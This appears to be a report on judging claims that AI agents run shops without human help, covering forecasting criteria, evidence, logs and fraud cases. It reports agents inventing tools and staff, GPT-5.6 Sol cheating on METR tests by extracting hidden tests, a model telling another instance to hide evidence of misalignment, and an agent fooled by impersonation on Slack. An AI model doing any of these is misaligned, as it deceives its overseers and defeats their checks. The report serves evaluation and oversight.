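HustleGPT shows why a limit is necessary. In March 2023 the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a $100 budget and asked it to be an entrepreneur, according to ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*. GPT-4 first told him to buy a domain name and set up a website that would earn commission on eco-friendly products. If the site had made $10,000, traders could have cited the market's rules to argue either that Fall was the AI's unpaid assistant or that he was a human intervening at every step.

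It is also unclear whether the $100 has to cover computing. A simulated year of running a vending machine costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol, so an agent that paid its own fees might spend its whole budget on them. If the deployer pays them, it has supplied an additional resource, which the rules forbid.

The rule against many attempts has a gap too. Suppose a deployer gives 1,000 agents $100 each to open online shops, and each has a 0.5% chance of earning $10,000 through luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, even though the deployer has spent $100,000 and most of the shops have failed. Success in retail depends on more than luck, but with this many attempts a few agents would succeed by chance.

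Precise numbers avoid such disputes but can exclude a case for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Reworked describes Felix Craft, an AI agent that received $1,000 and instructions to build something profitable. It launched a marketplace and took in over $62,000 in three weeks. It fails the Manifold test because it started with more than $100, regardless of how many of its decisions people made.

### Companies with an AI chief executive

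A threshold can also depend on a job title. will_aldred (2024), in *When will the first company with a market cap above the given figures*, asked Metaculus users to predict when an AI chief executive would first openly run a company with a market cap (the total value of its shares) above $1 billion or $1 trillion. In September 2025, the median dates from 18 forecasters were August 2050 for $1 billion and June 2065 for $1 trillion.

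By late October, the forecast dates were April 2054 for a billion-dollar company and December 2058 for a trillion-dollar one, with 19 forecasters, according to a list of related questions shown beside a question by another user, PhilippSchoenegger (2023). The gap between the two dates had shrunk from nearly 15 years to under five. With so few forecasters, one newcomer or a few revised forecasts can move a median by years.

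In December 2024, forecasts on Metaculus assigned a 6.9% probability to the event happening before January 2025, then only weeks away. Some of this may have come from forecasts that nobody had updated, but a forecaster could also have thought that the event had already happened.

In August 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon appointed Tang Yu, which it described as an AI-powered virtual humanoid robot, as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, according to Meta-Guide's *NetDragon's Four-Year Experiment with Tang Yu as China's Only Virtual CEO*. The headline "openly run by an AI CEO" leaves unclear whether a rotating post counts, whether the parent company's value can be used in place of the subsidiary's, and whether holding the title is enough. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* reports that Tang Yu and Mika, a robot appointed the same year by the spirits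 company Dictador, supported decisions while human executives kept the major ones.

The word "openly" makes this worse because the result then depends partly on what a company announces. A company would not meet the threshold if its human chief executive followed every AI recommendation without disclosing it, but a company that gave a robot a title for publicity could arguably meet it.

A harder case is the company in *A Fortune 500 company names an AI model as CEO*, a piece of fiction by the investment bank Saxo. A human "CEO-of-record" co-signs all the AI's actions. The AI can handle routine decisions automatically, but others need human consent or a full board review. The company openly has an AI chief executive, but if the co-signer can block an action by not signing, every action needs human approval and the AI runs no part of the business alone.

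Counting employees instead of titles is no better, because an owner who takes no salary could make every decision in a company that counts as having no people. In Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?*, traders asked what would happen if a company had "fewer than one person" because an AI did all the work. One replied that the AI's owner wouldn't matter, since the question is about the payroll.

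### Faults in the existing criteria

The three sets of rules for earning money can be compared directly.

| | Suleyman's test, 2023 | Manifold, $1 million | Manifold, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to keep trading | None | None | None |
| Human acts allowed | Approvals, opening a bank account, signing | Hired or voluntary work, acts the law requires | Signing and hiring, to an unstated extent |
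| Duration | "A few months" | Up to 12 months | None |
| Rule on many attempts | None | None | Only for activities like gambling |
| Judge | None named | None named | None named |

All three set a money target instead of requiring the agent to keep a business running, so an agent could pass by selling one fashionable product and then closing the shop. A deadline limits how long the agent may take to earn the money but doesn't require it to keep trading afterward. Revenue targets are even weaker. According to PYMNTS, Skyfall plans to have an AI run a small business worth up to $1 million. The AI could double that business's revenue by selling below cost.

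A threshold that leaves autonomy undefined is harder to fix. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, argues that predictions should be refutable, and contrasts "AIs can never reason" with the testable claim that an AI will never beat a human at Go. His own forecasting questions allow an AI system to do anything "as long as it doesn't receive human input". That condition works for an exam, but taken literally in a shop, it would forbid the agent from reading a customer's order.

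Listing the permitted human acts is more practical, though even a small task can need a long list. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt* was amended to limit its creator's input to a text prompt, then amended again the same day to let him open an account on the site that hosted the AI. A shop involves suppliers, banks, landlords and staff, so its deployer would have much more to list.

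A threshold can also go unmet because nobody tries. One trader sold shares in Manifold's *AGI When?* partly because somebody would have to bother to set up the test. Suleyman's test requires someone willing to risk $100,000. If no AI has passed by 2030, agents may have failed or few people may have paid for an attempt, and a yes-or-no forecasting question does not distinguish the two.

### Loose wording and sensible judges

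Loose wording has advantages. An author can write a question in ten minutes, and most outcomes will be obvious. If an AI made $50 million from an online shop whose only human workers packed boxes, few people would argue about the meaning of "autonomously". Exact wording can defeat its purpose, as when $900 of extra capital disqualifies Felix Craft, whereas loose wording lets a sensible author judge such a case by the question's intent.

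Some question authors say they will use their own judgement. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* can resolve to its author's "subjective credence" if nobody runs the necessary test. In another Manifold question, on damage caused by AI agents, the author said he would decide at his discretion, but promised not to trade and to consider only evidence submitted before the market closed. Those promises are good safeguards against self-interest, but traders still have to guess how he will read the rules. One commenter was already trying to work out whether damage from code that a human had approved would count.

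The defence also works best for cases that are unlikely to come first. Before an AI makes $50 million alone, another will probably make $1 million while its owner approves the large orders and fixes two mistakes, and loose wording helps least in cases like that.

A panel of judges can handle situations that no author foresaw, such as an agent that hires its own manager. It can also be more reliable than one person. If three judges each have an 80% chance of deciding correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. But their errors won't be independent if the deployer gives them all the same incomplete log, or if they share a vague idea of autonomy.

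Naming judges doesn't prevent disputes either. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders knew which two people had the final say but still disagreed about how strictly to read a clause on timing. Judges are also expensive if they have to read a year of logs, and they may no longer be available when a long-running question closes, such as the one about AI chief executives, which closes in 2100.

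It makes sense to use both methods. Written rules can cover the disputes that are already familiar, and judges can deal with the rest.

### A specimen criterion in seven parts

The criterion below is an illustration written for this report. No forecasting site or AI company uses it. It applies to a claim that an AI agent ran a shop without human intervention, except for the human acts the criterion permits.

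| Part | Requirement | Fault it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope of decisions | The agent makes all decisions about stock, prices and suppliers, and about staff if there are any. Its published instructions leave these decisions open. | "Autonomously" with no list of decisions |
| 2. Starting resources | The deployer publishes the starting sum and adds nothing later. The sum would run out within the year if the shop had no sales. The accounts include labour and computing at market prices. | A $100 limit that may or may not cover computing |
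| 3. Permitted human acts | People may do physical work as instructed, comply with a cited law or platform rule, restore broken infrastructure, clear incidental obstacles, supply facts that only the deployer has, monitor, and make upgrades scheduled before the start. They may perform one other act in the year, unless it saves the shop from insolvency. | Approval of "various points", and hiring to an unstated extent |
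| 4. Operating conditions | The shop trades with outside parties on a published schedule, pays its debts on time, stays solvent and keeps a ledger that matches its bank statements. | A money target in place of operation |
| 5. Duration and number of runs | Each run lasts 365 calendar days. The deployer registers every run before it starts, and more than half must pass. | "A few months", and one success among many attempts |
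| 6. Evidence | The deployer supplies the agent's full logs, a dated list of human acts and the bank statements. If any of these is missing and could change the verdict, the result is "undecided". | Reliance on a company's own blog post |
| 7. Adjudicator | The deployer and a known critic each choose a judge before the start, and those two choose a third. None has a stake in the result. The majority publishes its reasons. | No named judge |

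The threshold deliberately leaves out profit because part 4 already requires the shop to keep meeting its obligations, and part 2 prevents it from running on its starting capital alone.

Part 3 allows one extra act as a compromise between failing an agent for a single brief failure and letting an owner make the most important decisions herself. If interventions come at a constant rate, a year with one such act supports the claim that they happen less than once every 77 days, while a year with none supports less than once every 122 days. A deployer who wants to make a stronger claim needs a longer run.

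Under Part 5, the trick of running 1,000 shops no longer works, because five lucky successes are far fewer than half. A poor agent can still pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of surviving the year, a deployer that registers one shop has a 20% chance of passing. With three registered shops, at least two must survive, and the chance falls to about 10%. The verdict should therefore always include the number of runs.

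This process would require a deployer to wait a year, pay judges and reveal its agent's instructions, which competitors might copy. Newer models would also be available by the end. Scheduled upgrades reduce that last problem if the claim is about the whole system, and the judges could read the instructions in confidence, though readers would then have to trust the judges. The process would still be expensive, and it may not be worth paying for a company that only wants a profitable shop. But if a company advertises its shop as free of human intervention, other people have reason to check that claim.

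A forecasting site that adopted the criterion would also need to separate failed runs from a lack of attempts. It could publish one question on whether anyone will register a run by a given date and another on whether a registered run will pass. The second question would be void if nobody registered a run.

### Four cases under the criterion

No deployer in these cases registered a run or appointed judges, so all four would fail on procedure. The table shows only how each case fares on the other requirements.

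| Case | Part that decides it | Missing evidence | Verdict | Effect of loosening one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Vending-Bench 2 | 4, because there are no outside parties | None that could change the verdict | Fails | Accepting simulated customers leaves it failing part 5 |
| Project Vend, second phase | 3, because a human checked purchases | A full list of approvals and refusals | Fails | Allowing approvals leaves other forbidden acts |
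| Andon Market | 3, because people intervened in a dismissal | Bank statements and a full list of human acts | Fails | Leaving dismissals to people changes the verdict to undecided |
| Fixed-rule reseller | 1, because its programmer fixed the answers | None, since the case is hypothetical | Fails | Allowing fixed answers makes it pass |

Astra multiplied its starting money by 31 on average, while Suleyman's test requires only a tenfold increase. Judged by money alone, the benchmark result would look like a success, but the customers were software. Astra would pass the specimen threshold only if simulated customers and simulated days both counted. The result would then support a claim about managing a simulated shop, which is reasonable to measure but is different from running a real business.

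Project Vend fails even if the criterion allows purchase approvals, as Suleyman's test arguably does. Part 3 permits only one extra act, and Anthropic's changes to Claudius and the overturned vote for chief executive exceed that limit. A list of approvals would show how much control the human checker had, but it wouldn't change the result.

Of the real cases, Andon Market comes closest to meeting the threshold, but just dismissing the late worker involved three forbidden acts. If Andon Labs had announced before opening that people would decide dismissals, those acts would have been outside Luna's scope. The verdict would then be undecided, because the shop has not yet been open for a year and nobody outside the company has a full list of what its staff did.

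That case could still depend on the shop's finances. Luna estimated monthly costs of $14,300. At that rate, the original $100,000 would last seven months without sales, so the starting sum is small enough for part 2. If the shop kept losing money at the average rate of its first five months, it would have about $7,000 left after a year. It would therefore stay solvent unless its accounts left out more than $7,000 of computing or human labour.

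This arithmetic isn't needed to judge the reseller. If the reseller paid its bills for a year and nobody changed its four rules, it would satisfy every part except the first.

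## Checking a claim that no human intervened

Under the specimen criterion, the deployer has to provide a dated list of human acts, which is much harder for an outsider to check than the shop's profit. Records of the profit are held by others with no reason to protect the deployer, such as its bank, its suppliers and the tax office. But the deployer may hold the only record of an intervention. For example, if an engineer messages the agent to cancel an order, the message won't appear on any invoice.

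Sampling doesn't help much either. An accountant can check a few hundred invoices out of thousands, because an error she misses usually changes the profit only a little. But a single intervention makes "no human intervened" false. If people intervened on three days in a year and a checker reads everything from 30 days chosen at random, she has a 77% chance of missing all three. If they intervened on only one day, she would have to read 347 of the 365 days to have a 95% chance of finding it. So the checker needs the complete record, which the deployer usually holds.

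### The charges against Nate's founder

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with lying to investors about the app's automation. Nate was supposed to let customers buy from any online shop with a single tap, after which AI would choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details, and confirm the purchase. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes pitch materials in which Saniger told investors that Nate was "able to transact online without human intervention". When investors looked into this claim, he allegedly told them that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases" in which the AI failed.

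Prosecutors allege that Nate's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Other workers were in Romania, according to Fortune's *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (2025). Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say it could never complete purchases consistently. Before the 2021 holiday season, Saniger, the former CEO, allegedly had his engineers write bots to handle some orders, although he had repeatedly said that Nate did not use "dumb bots".

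Saniger faced one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission filed a civil complaint. Nate had raised about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025). The charges and the complaint do not prove how the app worked. The U.S. Attorney's Office stressed that every fact in its statement was an allegation and that Saniger was presumed innocent.

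If the allegations are true, nobody could have discovered the workers by using the app, because purchases would have arrived whether a person or software placed the order. Nate had the figure that investors needed on an internal "automation rate dashboard", but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. Payroll would have been a better place to look, because Nate would have had to pay hundreds of contractors.

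Bots can complete purchases without a human, so even a real rise in the automation rate would not have shown that AI, rather than bots, was doing the work. A checker has to find out whether a person made each decision and, if not, what did.

### What an outside checker would need

Most of the evidence for a shop comes from the deployer, but much of it can be compared with records that somebody else holds.

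| Evidence from the deployer | What it could reveal | Outside record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent logs, including tool calls | Which decisions the agent made, and who had written to it beforehand | Emails that suppliers and customers received |
| Messages between staff and the deployer | Instructions that bypassed the agent | Private interviews with the workers |
| Payment approvals | Who released each payment, and how long they took | Bank and card records |
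| Change history of prompts, tools and models | Changes made because the shop was in trouble | The model maker's bills, which show which model ran and when |
| A list of all runs, including abandoned ones | Failures that the deployer did not announce | A public register in which the deployer entered each run before it began |
| Payroll and contractors' invoices | People whose work nobody mentioned | Tax filings |

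Few published experiments report enough to fill in even the first column. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation in their survey lacked at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measured, documented interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. Many of the accounts came only from the experimenters and had limited independent verification. For example, an OpenAI employee reported that GPT-5.3 Codex had worked for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but no outsider had evaluated the result.

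Outside scrutiny can change what a result appears to show. A Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, and reported that the new version covered 94% of the original for about $1,100. Because the engineer had released the software, other programmers could examine it. They found security limitations and pointed out that the rebuild had relied heavily on existing tools and tests. A shop's customers can't check a claim of AI control in the same way, because a product doesn't show who decided to stock it.

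Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of their iPhone app experiment. Nobody can repeat that run exactly, but other researchers can use the logs to check the count of five interventions and look for any that the team missed.

A checker could also prevent interventions instead of searching for them. The deployer would agree to hand over its passwords for two weeks and keep only an emergency stop that recorded each use. The checker would choose the start date and give no warning, so that the deployer couldn't settle the difficult decisions the day before. If the shop traded normally, that would be better evidence than two weeks of logs, but it would cover only those two weeks, and the shop's workers could still help the agent. Few deployers would willingly lose access to a bank account that an agent controls, because agents can make serious mistakes, such as when one offered a Cybertruck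 for $1.

### What the logs leave out

Kapoor and colleagues warn that the logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no analysis is certain to find everything important in them. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 200 million tokens is 150 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 10,000 hours to read them, or about five years of full-time work.

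Evaluators have other models read the logs. In 2025, Andon Labs could still check almost every customer conversation across its seven vending machines by hand, but not all the agents' reasoning and tool calls, so it had oversight agents read short, overlapping stretches of messages. These agents could spot an obviously harmful message but often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was being truthful. A reasoning model later went through the history in larger chunks. Both systems could miss an intervention if an employee questioned a candle order and the agent cancelled it two weeks later, because the two events might not appear in the same stretch of the log.

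A long log makes it harder to find misconduct than to count interventions, because the agent writes most of the log. A checker can filter out the agent's output and read every message from a person. This works only if the log identifies people correctly. Andon Labs' software once showed its agents only the display names of people on Slack. Somebody copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human still had to complete each purchase. A checker relying on the names in that log would have counted a customer's trick as an instruction from the deployer. If an employee posted under a customer's name, the checker would miss a real intervention.

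Publishing everything would also harm people who never agreed to it. Luna posted a worker's salary in a public Slack channel, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, and releasing the full logs would show it to everyone else. Andon Labs anonymizes the excerpts it publishes and cuts messages it considers irrelevant. The cuts make the excerpts easier to read, but a reader can't tell whether a cut message prompted the agent's decision. A reasonable compromise would be to give the checker everything in confidence and publish an index of human messages that lists each message's time and sender's role but not its content.

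Logs don't record help that never passes through the agent's software. Kaia Rivera, who works at Andon Market, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation" because Luna forgets things, and that an AI boss with no humans "wouldn't work from what I'm seeing". Luna talks to its staff through Slack, and Andon Labs' researchers evaluate the messages, so they could find a reminder that Rivera typed there. If she noticed a forgotten task and did it herself, they would have to ask her to find out. A checker should interview workers like her without the deployer present, since the deployer is also their employer.

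### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent can't reliably say whether anybody helped it, because it has access only to its current context and its notes. It can't report that an engineer rewrote its instructions overnight unless those records show the change. If the deployer vetoes a purchase but tells the agent there is a shortage, the agent will report a supply problem.

Agents also make things up, and what they invent can exaggerate human involvement as easily as hide it. The GPT-5 vending agent that invented a purchasing tool gave the tool a name and a list of settings, and said that a person still had to click the final button. One of Andon Labs' founders warned that the company might replace the agent's model or shut the agent down, but the agent only promised to stop using the tool and never admitted that it did not exist.

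The agent that invented a four-person pricing team claimed that people in at least two of the team's roles reviewed every price change. Anyone who believed this would have recorded that humans approved every price in the shop. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, later made up findings from a nonexistent safety inspection report and a link to it. Luna offered to send a worker an advance on her pay through Venmo, though it had no Venmo account.

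A record of the agent's reasoning is more useful than its answers. In the pricing case, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no names to give, then chose four. But Andon Labs expects that a more capable model could realise that people monitor what it writes and leave out its real motives. An agent's account is therefore best used as a lead. If the agent mentions an approval, the checker can look for it in the bank's records.

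### Success by forbidden means

Even with a complete record, an evaluator must still decide whether to count a success that the agent achieved by breaking the rules. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, of which there are more than 100 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is expressed in human working time, but it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

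METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

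| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same tests of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

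The usual rule makes most sense for a claim about ability. A model that finds the answer to a test in hidden code has shown some skill at getting round the test, but it can't find an answer that way when a customer needs new software.

An evaluator can face the same choice with a shop. Suppose an agent manages a shop for 12 months. In eight it trades honestly and stays solvent, in two it stays solvent only by refusing refunds it owes, and in two it becomes insolvent. Its success rate is 67% if the dishonest months count as failures, 83% if they count as successes and 80% if the evaluator discards them. They should count as failures if the claim is that the business operated, because refunds are obligations. Discarding them would also overstate the agent's success rate if it cheats mostly in hard months, because the easier months would remain.

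Cheating customers doesn't change the number of interventions, because an agent can do it all year without any human help. A report should therefore give the number of interventions separately from how the agent treated its customers.

An agent could also cheat on the intervention count. The invented phone number in the app experiment was a mild example, since it let the agent avoid asking for help. More worryingly, METR mentions that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A deployer should therefore store the logs where the agent cannot edit them. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, which is another reason to publish the agent's instructions.

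### The interests of those who report

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR says it understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anyone judging an AI-run shop from the deployer's private logs would have the same problem. Before seeing the logs, the judges should get a written agreement that gives them the right to publish their verdict.

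A deployer can also mislead people without falsifying any record, by announcing only its best run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting measures such as pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a poor agent has a 10% chance of running a shop for a year without human intervention and a good one has a 90% chance. If each deployer registers a single shop, a success is nine times as likely with the good agent. But if the poor agent's deployer opens ten shops and announces only successes, it has a 65% chance of at least one. An announced success is then only about 1.4 times as likely with the good agent, so it is weak evidence that the agent is good.

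This problem will grow as more people use agents to run businesses. NanoCorp, a start-up listed in the directory of the investor Y Combinator, offers companies that an agent runs "with no human intervention" from a single prompt. The listing describes a product and is not evidence that any such company has lasted. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which outsiders can have agents run businesses.

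Andon Labs runs its vending machines, Andon Market, its café and its radio stations on Pion, a platform it developed. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, a Pion user sets the general direction, and an agent called Andonos keeps the other agents to it. Users can intervene at any level, so two businesses on Pion could differ widely in how much their owners decide. Users also get their updates through Andonos and need not deal with the other agents, so an owner who sincerely believes that nobody had to rescue her business may be relying on an agent's own account.

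Andon Labs gives a safety reason for opening Pion, a research preview with a waiting list. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of its announcement, the company has spent about two years studying when AI systems will be able to acquire resources by themselves. It wants to see agents fail and succeed in more kinds of business than it could run itself. It thinks that well-aligned agents under human supervision could make goods cheaper, but that a misaligned one could spend its earnings on its own aims. It admits that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. Observer reported that the founders made a similar case for their shop, writing that they would rather be first "while monitoring every interaction".

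The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main customers are AI labs, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Its Y Combinator directory entry, *Andon Labs*, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In 2025, though, Andon Labs said it would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until its models and controls were robust enough. The directory entry may describe the company's goal and the 2025 statement its practice at the time, but someone who read only the entry would misunderstand how its machines worked.

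Andon Labs has also published a lot that a company trying only to sell autonomy would have left out, including its losses and its staff's regular interventions. These admissions deserve more trust than its claims of autonomy because they make the product look worse. But they also partly serve its interests, since strange failures bring publicity and demand for safety testing. Petersson told the Times that the shop shows businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

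Even the basic financial claims are hard to check. The Japanese summary reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, while ixbt.com reports that the projects on Pion still lose money. Both could be true if rent and wages at the shop and café exceed what the machines earn, but outsiders can't tell without separate accounts for each business.

Andon Labs could fix the problem of selective reporting on Pion, because every business on the platform uses its software. The company could publish how many businesses have started, how many are still trading and how often their owners stepped in. An outside checker could compare those totals with the platform's billing records. Without published totals, a company whose owner announces that it ran by itself for a year could be the one success among hundreds of failures.
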